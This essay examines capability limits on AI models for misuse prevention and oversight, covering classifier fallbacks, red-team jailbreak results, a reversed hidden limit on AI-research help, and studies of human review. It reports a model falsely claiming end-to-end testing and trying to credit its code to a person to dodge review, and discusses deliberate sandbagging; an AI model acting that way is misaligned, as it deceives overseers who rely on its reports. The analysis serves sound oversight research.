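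These limits are meant to prevent misuse and don't depend on what an honest user could check. An overseer-relative limit could use the same mechanisms, though. Anthropic at first hid one of these misuse limits from users, and the dispute over it was partly about what an overseer needs to know.

### How a request reaches a weaker model

Anthropic's system card for the two models describes what happens to requests about computer security:

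1. A *probe*, a small program that reads the model's activations, screens all traffic. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each activation by a number learned from examples, adds up the results and flags any total above a threshold.
2. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, reads the conversations that the probe flags. It decides whether to block them, taking the probe's verdict into account.
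3. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and the user sees a notice. Companies that connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted in to the fallback.

The probe needs so little compute that it can run on everything, while the slower classifier runs only on the suspicious part. O'Brien and colleagues divided the work similarly when they filtered training data.

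To train the classifier, Anthropic collected forbidden exchanges about hacking and added versions disguised with *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. It gave extra weight to long tasks because they allow the most widespread abuse. In a test of building attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. A long attack can start with steps that look like ordinary programming, so the stronger model may do some of the work before the weaker one takes over.

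Other classifiers look for biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by distillation, and work on building the most advanced AI models.

Fallback limits an assistant to a level of ability the company already knows. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 wrote about ten times as many complete Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. A Fable 5 user whose hacking requests all fall back to Opus 4.8 gets roughly that model's hacking ability. In the formula *a* ≤ *h*, Anthropic has in effect set *h* to the ability of a model it had already released.

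Vetted users get access to more abilities, one domain at a time. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software, can use the model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a second programme that would give biologists the biology and chemistry abilities but keep the cyber limits. Anthropic vets people for their purposes. If a company instead based permissions on what each team can check, it would have to test the team's judgement as well as its honesty.

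### What honest users lose

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. This average is a poor guide to any particular user's experience, because biologists will trigger fallbacks constantly and people who write advertisements rarely will. Scores in Anthropic's system card show that the effect on software work also varied a good deal. Fable 5's scores include its fallbacks.

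| Test | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Pro) | 69.2% | 80% | 80.3% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 83.4% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Tasks in a command-line terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 82.7% | 84.3% | 88.0% |

Fable 5 kept almost all of the stronger model's lead on the first two tests but lost about 70% of it on the third, where 20.9% of attempts triggered a fallback, presumably because commands for running a server look a lot like commands for attacking one. If the fallbacks caused all of that loss, they lowered the score on those attempts by about 18 points on average, but some of the loss may be due to chance.

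In another test, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form. Anthropic didn't report a Fable 5 score on it because the cyber classifiers block that kind of task altogether. They would also block someone trying to rebuild their own program after losing its source code.

Anthropic found that its strongest models could predict, better than specialised models, how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy but might also help someone design a dangerous virus. The company no longer trusted a narrow list of forbidden topics, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests, not just those about weapons, to Opus 4.8 instead.

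Even a good classifier will interrupt many honest people, because misuse is rare. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 99 harmful ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95% of its flags are mistakes. If the developer makes the classifier stricter, so that it catches 99.9% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it stops about one more harmful request and interrupts about 3,000 more harmless ones.

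Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also protects against minor jailbreaks, because a trick that gets slightly past the classifier reaches only the harmless requests in the margin, not the dangerous ones beyond it.

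### How well the limit holds

A deployed limit is only as strong as the safeguards around the model. Anthropic expected the cyber safeguards to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them whenever someone found a serious way through. The tests before release gave mixed results:

- An automated attacker, based on a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without its usual refusals, had up to 400 turns to get a short hacking task done. It could split the task into smaller pieces and go back when blocked. It completed 5% of tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7.
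- Members of the public made about 100,000 attempts for prize money, mostly without success. Two got through, each on a single, fairly simple task. They were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and couldn't automate their attempts or go back after a block.
- Trajectory Labs, a testing company, found a way to exploit a flaw in Firefox, also using Opus 4.8. It had developed the method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it.
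- AISI had a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. About two days later it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one.

Days of delay help against outsiders, because the company can watch for attacks and repair the classifier. It is less clear how much the results would reassure an overseer who distrusts the assistant itself, because in all these tests somebody was asking the model for help with hacking. An assistant that broke into a system on its own initiative during an ordinary job might never receive a suspicious request. The probe could still detect the break-in, since it uses the model's activations as well as the text, but Anthropic trained the cyber safeguards to catch users' attempts at misuse.

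The classifiers also give no protection once somebody has stolen the weights. Anthropic thought that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, but it didn't believe that such states were making this a priority. A model that had never learned the biology would carry less of this risk.

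### A limit that users couldn't see

The original version of the system card also described a limit on help with AI research. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Anthropic said that recent models could accelerate their own development. Anthropic would therefore make Claude less effective at work on the most advanced language models, such as work on the systems that prepare and run pretraining, the networks of computers used for training, and the design of AI chips. Users would get no notice and no fallback. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

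The card named three possible methods:

- Prompt modification. The system changes the user's request, or adds instructions to it, before the model reads it.
- Steering vectors. While the model is working, the system adds a fixed list of numbers to its activations, which pushes its processing in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The developer trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights alone. In a common version, the add-on to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights consists of two narrow tables with 65,536 numbers in total, less than half a per cent as many.

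If **h** is the list of activations at some layer and **v** the steering vector, the layer passes on

**h**′ = **h** + *c* · **v**,

where *c* sets the strength of the push. Suppose a layer had only two activations, (3, 1), the vector was (−1, 2) and *c* was 0.5. The next layer would receive (2.5, 2). A developer might find such a vector by comparing the model's average activations when it gives good answers with those when it gives poor ones. RMU, the unlearning method, also disrupts activations, but it does so by changing the weights permanently. A system can apply a steering vector to one request and leave it out of the next.

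Weakening a model while it works can have side effects. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden limit made Mythos 5's reasoning fail repeatedly and led to apparent distress. The company says the version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

Anthropic said it did this because it might otherwise speed up other developers who were building systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. It said it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but without the limit, Claude would still have helped the companies most willing to break that rule.

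### Two days of objections

The reaction was immediate and mostly hostile. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports objections from researchers who often disagree about openness and safety.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, objected most to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for hacking and biology, though he found them frustrating. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without him being told "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier and a notice for AI research too, and suspected the company was protecting its lead.

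Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the policy strengthened the claim that AI companies use talk of safety to justify behaving like monopolists. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He argued that the frontier would still advance and one company would gain power over the rest.

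Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, said the hidden limit would hold back people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. This seems the weakest of these objections, because the limit covered building large language models and little else. Cancer researchers were much more likely to run into the biology classifier, and they would be notified if they did.

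Within two days of the launch, Anthropic agreed to make its safeguard on AI development requests visible. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic had chosen an invisible one, which can cover a narrower set of requests, to release the model quickly with very few false alarms. It now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests about AI development would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like other flagged requests.

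The first choice, a silent safeguard, had a real advantage because people can't easily tell whether an attempt to get around it has worked. When a visible safeguard blocks someone, they learn that their wording failed and can try another. The developer then has to block a wider range of wordings, which catches more innocent requests. Goldman reports that Anthropic warned of more false alarms after the change to a visible limit. The visible limit therefore interrupts more people, but it doesn't deceive them. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it didn't fully repair the broken trust, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the limit on AI research altogether.

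### Can an assistant honestly do less than its best?

An assistant can do less than it is able to without deceiving anyone. Someone who pays for a cheap model knows that better ones exist, and someone whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 sees a notice. Hidden weakening is deceptive because the user relies on an answer without knowing that somebody deliberately made it worse.

Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a public document, but the document ran to 319 pages, and even a user who had read the right paragraph couldn't know which answers were affected. An accountant who suspects a client of fraud can turn down the work, but if she accepts it and deliberately puts errors in the accounts, disclosing this in her firm's terms of business doesn't make her honest. The classifier would also sometimes have flagged people who weren't breaking any rule.

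Telling users that some answers are weakened, without marking which ones, also leaves them unsure what caused a given error. Suppose the system weakens 1% of an engineer's answers, and that 60% of the weakened answers and 5% of the others contain an error. When the engineer finds an error, there is an 11% chance that it came from a weakened answer. Most errors are ordinary mistakes, but the engineer can't tell which, so each one is less reliable evidence of how far to trust the assistant on the next task.

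A model under steering may not detect that its answers are worse, in which case the company, not the model, is being deceptive. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes the hidden limit as sandbagging that the company triggers on purpose. It argues that training a model to behave a certain way can't guarantee how the system built around it will behave, and that AI companies should also give guarantees about the running system.

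The strongest reason against hiding such a limit, at least for supervision, is that the user is often also the overseer. Anthropic treated the user as a suspect, as developers do whenever they set limits to prevent misuse. But an engineer who asks Fable 5 for training code will also check that code, and needs to know how capable the model was and whether it was trying. An outside researcher who measured the model's skill at AI development would also have got a falsely low result. A designer who limits an assistant for its overseer's benefit has no reason to hide the limit from the overseer, though there might be reasons to hide it from the assistant.

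### Eighteen days without the model

On 12 June, the day after Anthropic's explanation appeared, the US government imposed export controls on both models, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the country. Anthropic said it suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Some American organisations were allowed to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (see also Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

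The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 and two competitors' models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

If that is right, the bypass gave the researchers no abilities beyond those of the model that Fable 5 would otherwise have passed their requests to. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. By the company's own account, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

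Although its own evidence indicated that the bypass was minor, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests from honest users during routine coding.

Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, that the industry score jailbreaks on four points:

1. how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
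2. how many kinds of attack it works for;
3. how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
4. how easily other people can find it.

The Amazon bypass would score low on the first point. The same question is useful for any limit that works by falling back to a weaker model, because a breach matters only to the extent that the stronger model does something the weaker one wouldn't.

### Looser limits from August

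Over the following months Anthropic narrowed its classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported on 7 August that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Users should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. If the update mostly removed unnecessary fallbacks, as Anthropic intended, then most of the biology fallbacks in the first two months had been unnecessary. In the apps, users had still received an answer from Opus 4.8, but they had gone without the better model for questions that patients and students ask.

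In September Fable 5.1 replaced the earlier model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms in computer security, partly because users may now ask the model to find flaws in software, though not to write exploits for those flaws. Opus 5 has the same limit. Letting users ask for flaws matters more to overseers than one would guess from the percentage, because under the June rules a reviewer who asked Fable 5 to look for security holes could have ended up with the weaker model.

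Anthropic could make these changes without retraining the main model because they control access. A developer who has filtered biology out of the training data can't quickly restore it for a hospital that later needs it. But a company that can loosen a limit quickly can also do so under commercial pressure.

### Who keeps the full ability

Anthropic continued to offer one model in two configurations when it released Fable 5.1 alongside Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards. In both generations, the limits apply to customers, while the underlying model keeps its abilities and remains available to Anthropic.

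Anthropic's June system card says that its staff used Mythos 5 extensively before the release, including to investigate a new direction for steering a model, which is AI research. The company judged that the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. So Howard was right that the limit on AI research didn't apply equally, although Anthropic's argument was about developers with weaker safeguards, and it presumably didn't count itself among them.

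The limit has one benefit for control as well as for preventing misuse. Anthropic considered whether Claude might undermine research at another AI company, where Anthropic can monitor it much less well than it can internally. It counted the limit as a moderate protection because other leading developers now have less reason to give Fable 5 important research work, which leaves it fewer chances to sabotage that work.

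Inside Anthropic, that protection is missing and overseers have to rely on review. The system card lists some of the model's failings compared with human researchers. In one case, Claude said it had tested its work end to end when it hadn't. In another, it tried to claim that a person had written its code, to avoid a second review. Fable 5's classifiers would probably not have flagged either case, since they are built to detect dangerous subjects, not an assistant misleading its reviewers about ordinary work.

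## Do people supervise better when the assistant is less able?

Reviewers can miss faults they are able to recognise, because an assistant is usually right and checking its work is tedious. A less able assistant might keep them more alert. One experiment with recruiters tested this directly, and studies of chess engines, doctors and people who make decisions with AI help provide indirect evidence. Nearly all of this work concerns unintentional mistakes by an AI, so it is better evidence about ordinary review than about catching an assistant that is trying to deceive its reviewers.

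### Recruiters and their AI advisers

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) starts from a model of a person who can either accept an AI's advice or make the effort to find the right answer. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and the effort takes 0.1 off that value. If the AI's advice is 85% likely to be right, accepting it yields 0.85 on average and checking yields 0.9, so the person checks and always decides correctly. If a better AI's advice is 92% likely to be right, accepting it yields 0.92, so the person stops checking and is wrong 8% of the time. The better AI leads to worse decisions, although the person is better off overall because they save the effort.

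In this model, the harm comes from an AI that is good enough that people stop checking it but still makes errors they need to catch. A perfect AI would not cause this harm, because nobody would need to check it.

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. He built the applications from an international survey that measured people's mathematical skill, so he knew which applicants met the standard. The recruiters had to choose on mathematical ability alone and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI or one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the other 32 counted. The figures below exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

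| AI's own accuracy | Recommendations the recruiters followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

The effect on time is clear, with recruiters who had the 75% AI spending about 60% longer on each application than those who had the 85% AI. But the group with the better AI took about as long as the group with none, so it is at least as accurate to say that the weaker AI made people more attentive as that the better one made them less so.

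The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Recruiters with the weaker AI were right one percentage point more often, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). A second measure also took into account how confident the recruiters were in each decision, on a scale from 1 to 10. It averaged about 7.4 with the weaker AI and 7.2 with the better one, a difference on the border of statistical significance. Most of the benefit came from recruiters with a lot of hiring experience.

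Dell'Acqua's averages allow a rough estimate of how often recruiters overrode the AI when it was wrong and when it was right. Recruiters with the 85% AI overrode about half of its mistakes and 22% of its correct recommendations. Those with the 75% AI overrode nearly all of its mistakes and 31% of its correct recommendations. "Nearly all" is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time without help, so these estimates indicate the direction of the difference at most. They suggest that recruiters with the weaker AI overrode a larger share of its mistakes, but also a larger share of its correct recommendations.

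In the model, effort always leads to the right answer, but the real recruiters were less accurate than the better AI however hard they tried. Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that this AI would have scored 85% by itself, and that its users lowered that to 74%. He thinks the firm should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy made the difference. According to the instructions, the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". If this wording made people less careful, the firm could keep the better AI and describe it more soberly. He expects the difference in the recruiters' accuracy to disappear if somebody repeats the experiment, but is more optimistic that the difference in time would persist.

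Even if a weaker assistant gets closer supervision, the finished work may be worse. Suppose an able assistant makes a mistake in 2% of tasks and its reviewer catches half of them, while a weaker one makes a mistake in 10% and its more alert reviewer catches 80%. Mistakes then remain in 1% of the able assistant's tasks and 2% of the weaker one's. An overseer who is mainly afraid of sabotage might still prefer the weaker assistant, because its reviewer would stop 80% of sabotage attempts instead of 50%. This assumes that reviewers catch sabotage as often as they catch ordinary mistakes, which the recruiters' experiment couldn't test.

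### When the AI is the better judge

The recruiters' result is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together, all published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expresses each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

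People working with an AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In more than 95% of these systems, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. That person can improve on the AI's answers only by knowing when to overrule it. Suppose that an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a person on 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. A person who always defers to the AI scores 90%. One who insists on their own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, scores 80%. To improve on the AI, the person has to distinguish the seven questions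 that the AI gets wrong from the 27 that they get wrong themselves.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI over themselves. In one set of experiments, people did two different tasks with help from the same sort of AI, which was right 73% of the time. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

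This is not a reason to weaken the AI. The combination is compared with whichever of the person or the AI does better alone, so a worse AI can make the combination look good merely by lowering that standard. Help from the AI improved people's performance over working alone more when the AI was better than they were (*g* = 0.74) than when it was worse. And in the two tasks above, the AI's accuracy was the same and only the people's skill differed.

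Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with an AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the much smaller group of experiments that also measured the AI alone, people with an AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also differ too much for the averages to predict any particular case, but on average the problem has persisted with more capable AI.

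These results are averages over all answers and count every mistake equally. A company may have a person check the assistant's actions to stop one disastrous action in 10,000, and could reasonably accept slightly worse routine decisions in exchange. But the person must be able to recognise the disastrous action, and few of these experiments tested anything like that.

### Giving up accuracy where nobody relies on it

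An AI can also be less accurate in places where it costs its user little. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled an overseer who either accepts an AI's recommendation or does the task personally. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and doing the task personally costs λ in effort. If the overseer is right with probability *r*, they should accept whenever the AI's confidence is at least

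*r* − λ/(1 + β).

An overseer who never errs accepts the assistant's answer at 75% confidence or more when λ = 0.5 and the penalty for a mistake, β, is 1. If β is 5, the threshold rises to about 92%.

Below the threshold, the AI's accuracy doesn't matter because the overseer ignores the AI. Suppose one AI is sure of 40 cases in 100, all correctly, and gets 42 of the other 60 right. A second AI is sure of 60, all correctly, but gets only 20 of the other 40 right. The second is less accurate overall (80% against 82%), but its overseer has to decide only 40 cases instead of 60. With the values above, the average payoff per case is 0.80 with the second AI, compared with 0.70 with the first.

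Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise this joint payoff instead of accuracy. This worked on artificial data that they had designed to illustrate the point. One model's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, while the payoff from its actual right and wrong answers rose from 0.59 to 0.65.

The method failed when tested on four sets of real records, covering credit, loans, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The models usually did better on expected payoff, which gives extra credit for being confident in a right answer, but the payoff from actual answers fell on all four. No people took part, since a formula stood in for the overseer. The argument is sound within its limits, but nobody has yet shown in this setting that a real overseer would benefit. It is also a better argument for a predictable assistant, whose user knows when to rely on it, than for a weak one.

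### Chess with a weaker partner

Chess offers a cleaner test of whether an expert can be too good for its partner. Engines play far better than people, and players who copy an engine's move often can't follow it up. Researchers also have a convincing stand-in for a weak human player. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, an engine that learned from human games to predict what a player of a chosen standard would do, including the mistakes. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), Maia matches over half of human moves, even though a player usually has more than 30 to choose from each turn.

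Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, paired strong engines with a Maia that played like someone in the bottom fifth or so of an online chess site. They used two team games:

- In tag team, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner makes it, and they can't confer.
- In hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one chooses the move.

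The opposing team paired another copy of Maia with Leela, a superhuman engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Hamade and colleagues built three strong partners to play against that team. The first was Maia with the ability to search ahead. The second looked a couple of moves ahead and took into account how likely a weak player was to make each move. The third was a copy of Leela that had trained further in the team games.

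All three beat Leela's team in both games. The engine that allowed for weak players did best at tag team, with about 66% of the points, and Maia with search did best at hand and brain, with 60%. Yet Leela beat them easily at ordinary chess, where Maia with search took 0.5% of the points and the other two took less than 15%.

At tag team, the engine that allowed for weak players gave away slightly more of its team's chance of winning with each of its own moves than Leela did (1.37 percentage points against 1.16). It still won, because its partner gave away much less than Leela's partner did (3.37 points against 4.21). This gap arose partly because the engine left its partner in positions that a weak player could handle, which would help an overseer, and partly because it set traps for the opposing weak player, which would not.

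The successful engines were strong players that gave up a little strength to suit a particular partner. Weakness alone didn't produce their wins. When Hamade and colleagues let plain Maia play hand and brain by itself, with no stronger partner to disagree with, it took only 40% of the points against Leela's team.

The engines were also fairly specific to the partners they were built for. An engine built for the general version of Maia still did better than Leela when paired with 18 of 23 versions trained to imitate individual players, though by a smaller margin. Engines built for Maia lost when their partner was a different weak engine that matched Maia's standard but played in another style. Similarly, an assistant that a company made easy for its average reviewer to follow might not suit an unusual one. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single model that covers every standard of play and how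 players improve, which could help a designer adjust an assistant as its partner gets better.

All the partners were programs, and they had to continue from a position, not judge whether the strong engine had played honestly. The experiment is most relevant to an overseer who may have to take over partway through a task, for example by finishing code after stopping the assistant that was writing it.

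### Losing the skill to supervise

Overseers may also get worse at a task because an assistant does it for them. This would lower the overseer's ability *o* in the formula *a* ≤ *o* + *m*, so a limit that was safe last year could be too loose now.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, the study compared two sets of examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the centres introduced the technology and 648 from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5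 percentage points.

Nobody randomly assigned examinations to the two periods, so the patients, the season or some other change at the centres could explain part of the drop. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* notes that the known differences between patients and procedures should have raised the detection rate. This makes a simple change in patients a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule out the others.

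A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
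|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. The experienced doctors' results are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in the Polish study. But there were only six experienced doctors, the two studies counted different kinds of growth, and neither study was randomised. Loss of skill remains a real possibility, but nobody has established that it happens.

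Neither study compared a better AI with a worse one. A less able assistant might preserve its overseers' skill by leaving them more of the work. But regular practice without any assistant could do the same, and would also show whether their skill was declining.

### Does weakness itself help?

Dell'Acqua's weaker AI also made its users work harder, and the chess engines that beat Leela's team were weaker than Leela but also easier to play alongside. A designer who only made an assistant weaker might therefore get none of the benefit. The evidence that weakness itself helps is poor. It rests mainly on a borderline difference among recruiters who would have done better to trust the stronger AI, and plain Maia, the weakest chess engine, lost.

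The data favour an assistant whose work its overseer can follow. The chess results support this, and people also checked solutions faster and more accurately when the model had been trained to convince a weaker verifier. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more when it explained itself, though their earlier analysis found no such effect. Explanations can also mislead, because training on people's approval can teach a model to argue convincingly for wrong answers. Overseers need explanations that help them find mistakes, but most of these experiments measured only whether the final answers improved.

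Some evidence supports making users put in more effort, but mainly when they have the skill to benefit from it. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* (2026) calls the recruiters' results "clear and striking", which is too strong for the accuracy figures. It doesn't recommend worse AI, but suggests having the assistant signal uncertainty about borderline cases, or having users engage with a case before they see the recommendation. Nobody tested either idea on the recruiters. An experimenter could start with Collins's idea of presenting the better AI to users under the weaker one's description, which would show whether people can stay alert without a less able assistant.

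A company can also give the overseer a separate part of the job instead of asking them to approve everything. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few to support a conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results than people achieved alone, and better results than either the person or the assistant achieved alone, whichever did better. But dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. An overseer who does one part of a job may also never see what goes wrong in another.

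## When is a limit worth its cost, compared with strengthening the overseer?

If reviewers miss too many of an assistant's faults, a company can limit the assistant's abilities or help the reviewers find more faults. A limit reduces the work the assistant can do, while better checking takes people, time and computation. The choice depends mostly on how much damage a missed fault would do and how many faults the reviewers miss.

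### An illustrative cost model

The numbers in this model are invented. The net value of giving a task to an assistant is

net value = value of the work − (chance of a serious fault × share of faults missed × loss from a missed fault).

Suppose a company can choose among three assistants. One is as capable as its overseer (a capability gap of 0), and the other two are more capable. Each makes a serious fault in 1% of tasks. The more capable assistants do more valuable work, but the overseer misses more of their faults.

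| Capability gap | Value of the work | Faults missed | Net value if a missed fault costs 5,000 | If it costs 15,000 | If it costs 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 95 | 85 | 70 |
| 1 | 140 | 30% | 125 | 95 | 50 |
| 2 | 170 | 60% | 140 | 80 | −10 |

The most capable assistant is the best choice when a missed fault costs less than 10,000, and the middle one is best between 10,000 and 20,000. Between 20,000 and 100,000, the company should limit the assistant to the overseer's level of ability. Above 100,000, even that assistant does more harm than good, and the company shouldn't hand over the task.

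If better oversight cuts the share of faults missed at gap 2 from 60% to 20%, and each missed fault costs 30,000, the most capable assistant's net value rises from −10 to 110. That beats the limited assistant's 70 as long as the extra oversight costs less than 40 per task. If the extra oversight only cut the missed share to a third of faults, the two assistants would have the same net value before counting its cost. If a missed fault cost more than 70,000, the limited assistant with ordinary oversight would be the better choice even if the extra oversight were free.

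In the model, every assistant has the same chance of a serious fault, which is doubtful. More capable assistants should make fewer honest mistakes. If the most capable one made half as many mistakes, its net value at a loss of 30,000 would be 80, and the company wouldn't need the limit. But sabotage might become more likely as ability grows, for the same reason that a competent vizier is more tempted to join a plot. Companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant, depending on whether they worry more about mistakes or sabotage.

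The share of faults the overseer misses is the hardest number to determine. Experiments on how oversight scales suggest that it depends on the task as well as on the gap in ability between the AI and its overseer.

### AI critics

One way to lower the share of faults that an overseer misses is to have a second AI point them out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to do this for code. They paid contractors to put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward CriticGPT for the kind of critique the contractors rated highly.

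CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone. They contributed mainly by throwing out bad comments, so they reported fewer imaginary bugs.

These were short pieces of code, far from a million-line pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later reviewer at OpenAI that can read a whole code base and run the program. It checks every pull request inside the company. It comments on 36% of those written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of these comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. These figures show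 that many of the comments are useful, but they don't measure the share of faults that the reviewer misses.

Trębacz and colleagues want a comment to appear only when its expected benefit is positive:

chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a bug would take 60 minutes to repair later, a reviewer's comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 5. A comment with an 80% chance of being right saves 48 − 10 − 1 = 37 minutes on average. One with a 15% chance loses about 5 minutes (9 − 10 − 4.25 = −5.25), so the reviewer should not make it.

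OpenAI accepted that its reviewer would miss some bugs so that developers wouldn't start ignoring it because of false alarms. That makes sense for ordinary bugs, but if a fault would waste 30,000 minutes, even a comment with a 1% chance of being right would save almost 300 minutes on average. Overseers who worry about rare disasters therefore need a reviewer that flags more possible faults, at least in the most dangerous changes, and people who will tolerate its false alarms.

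### What to show the person

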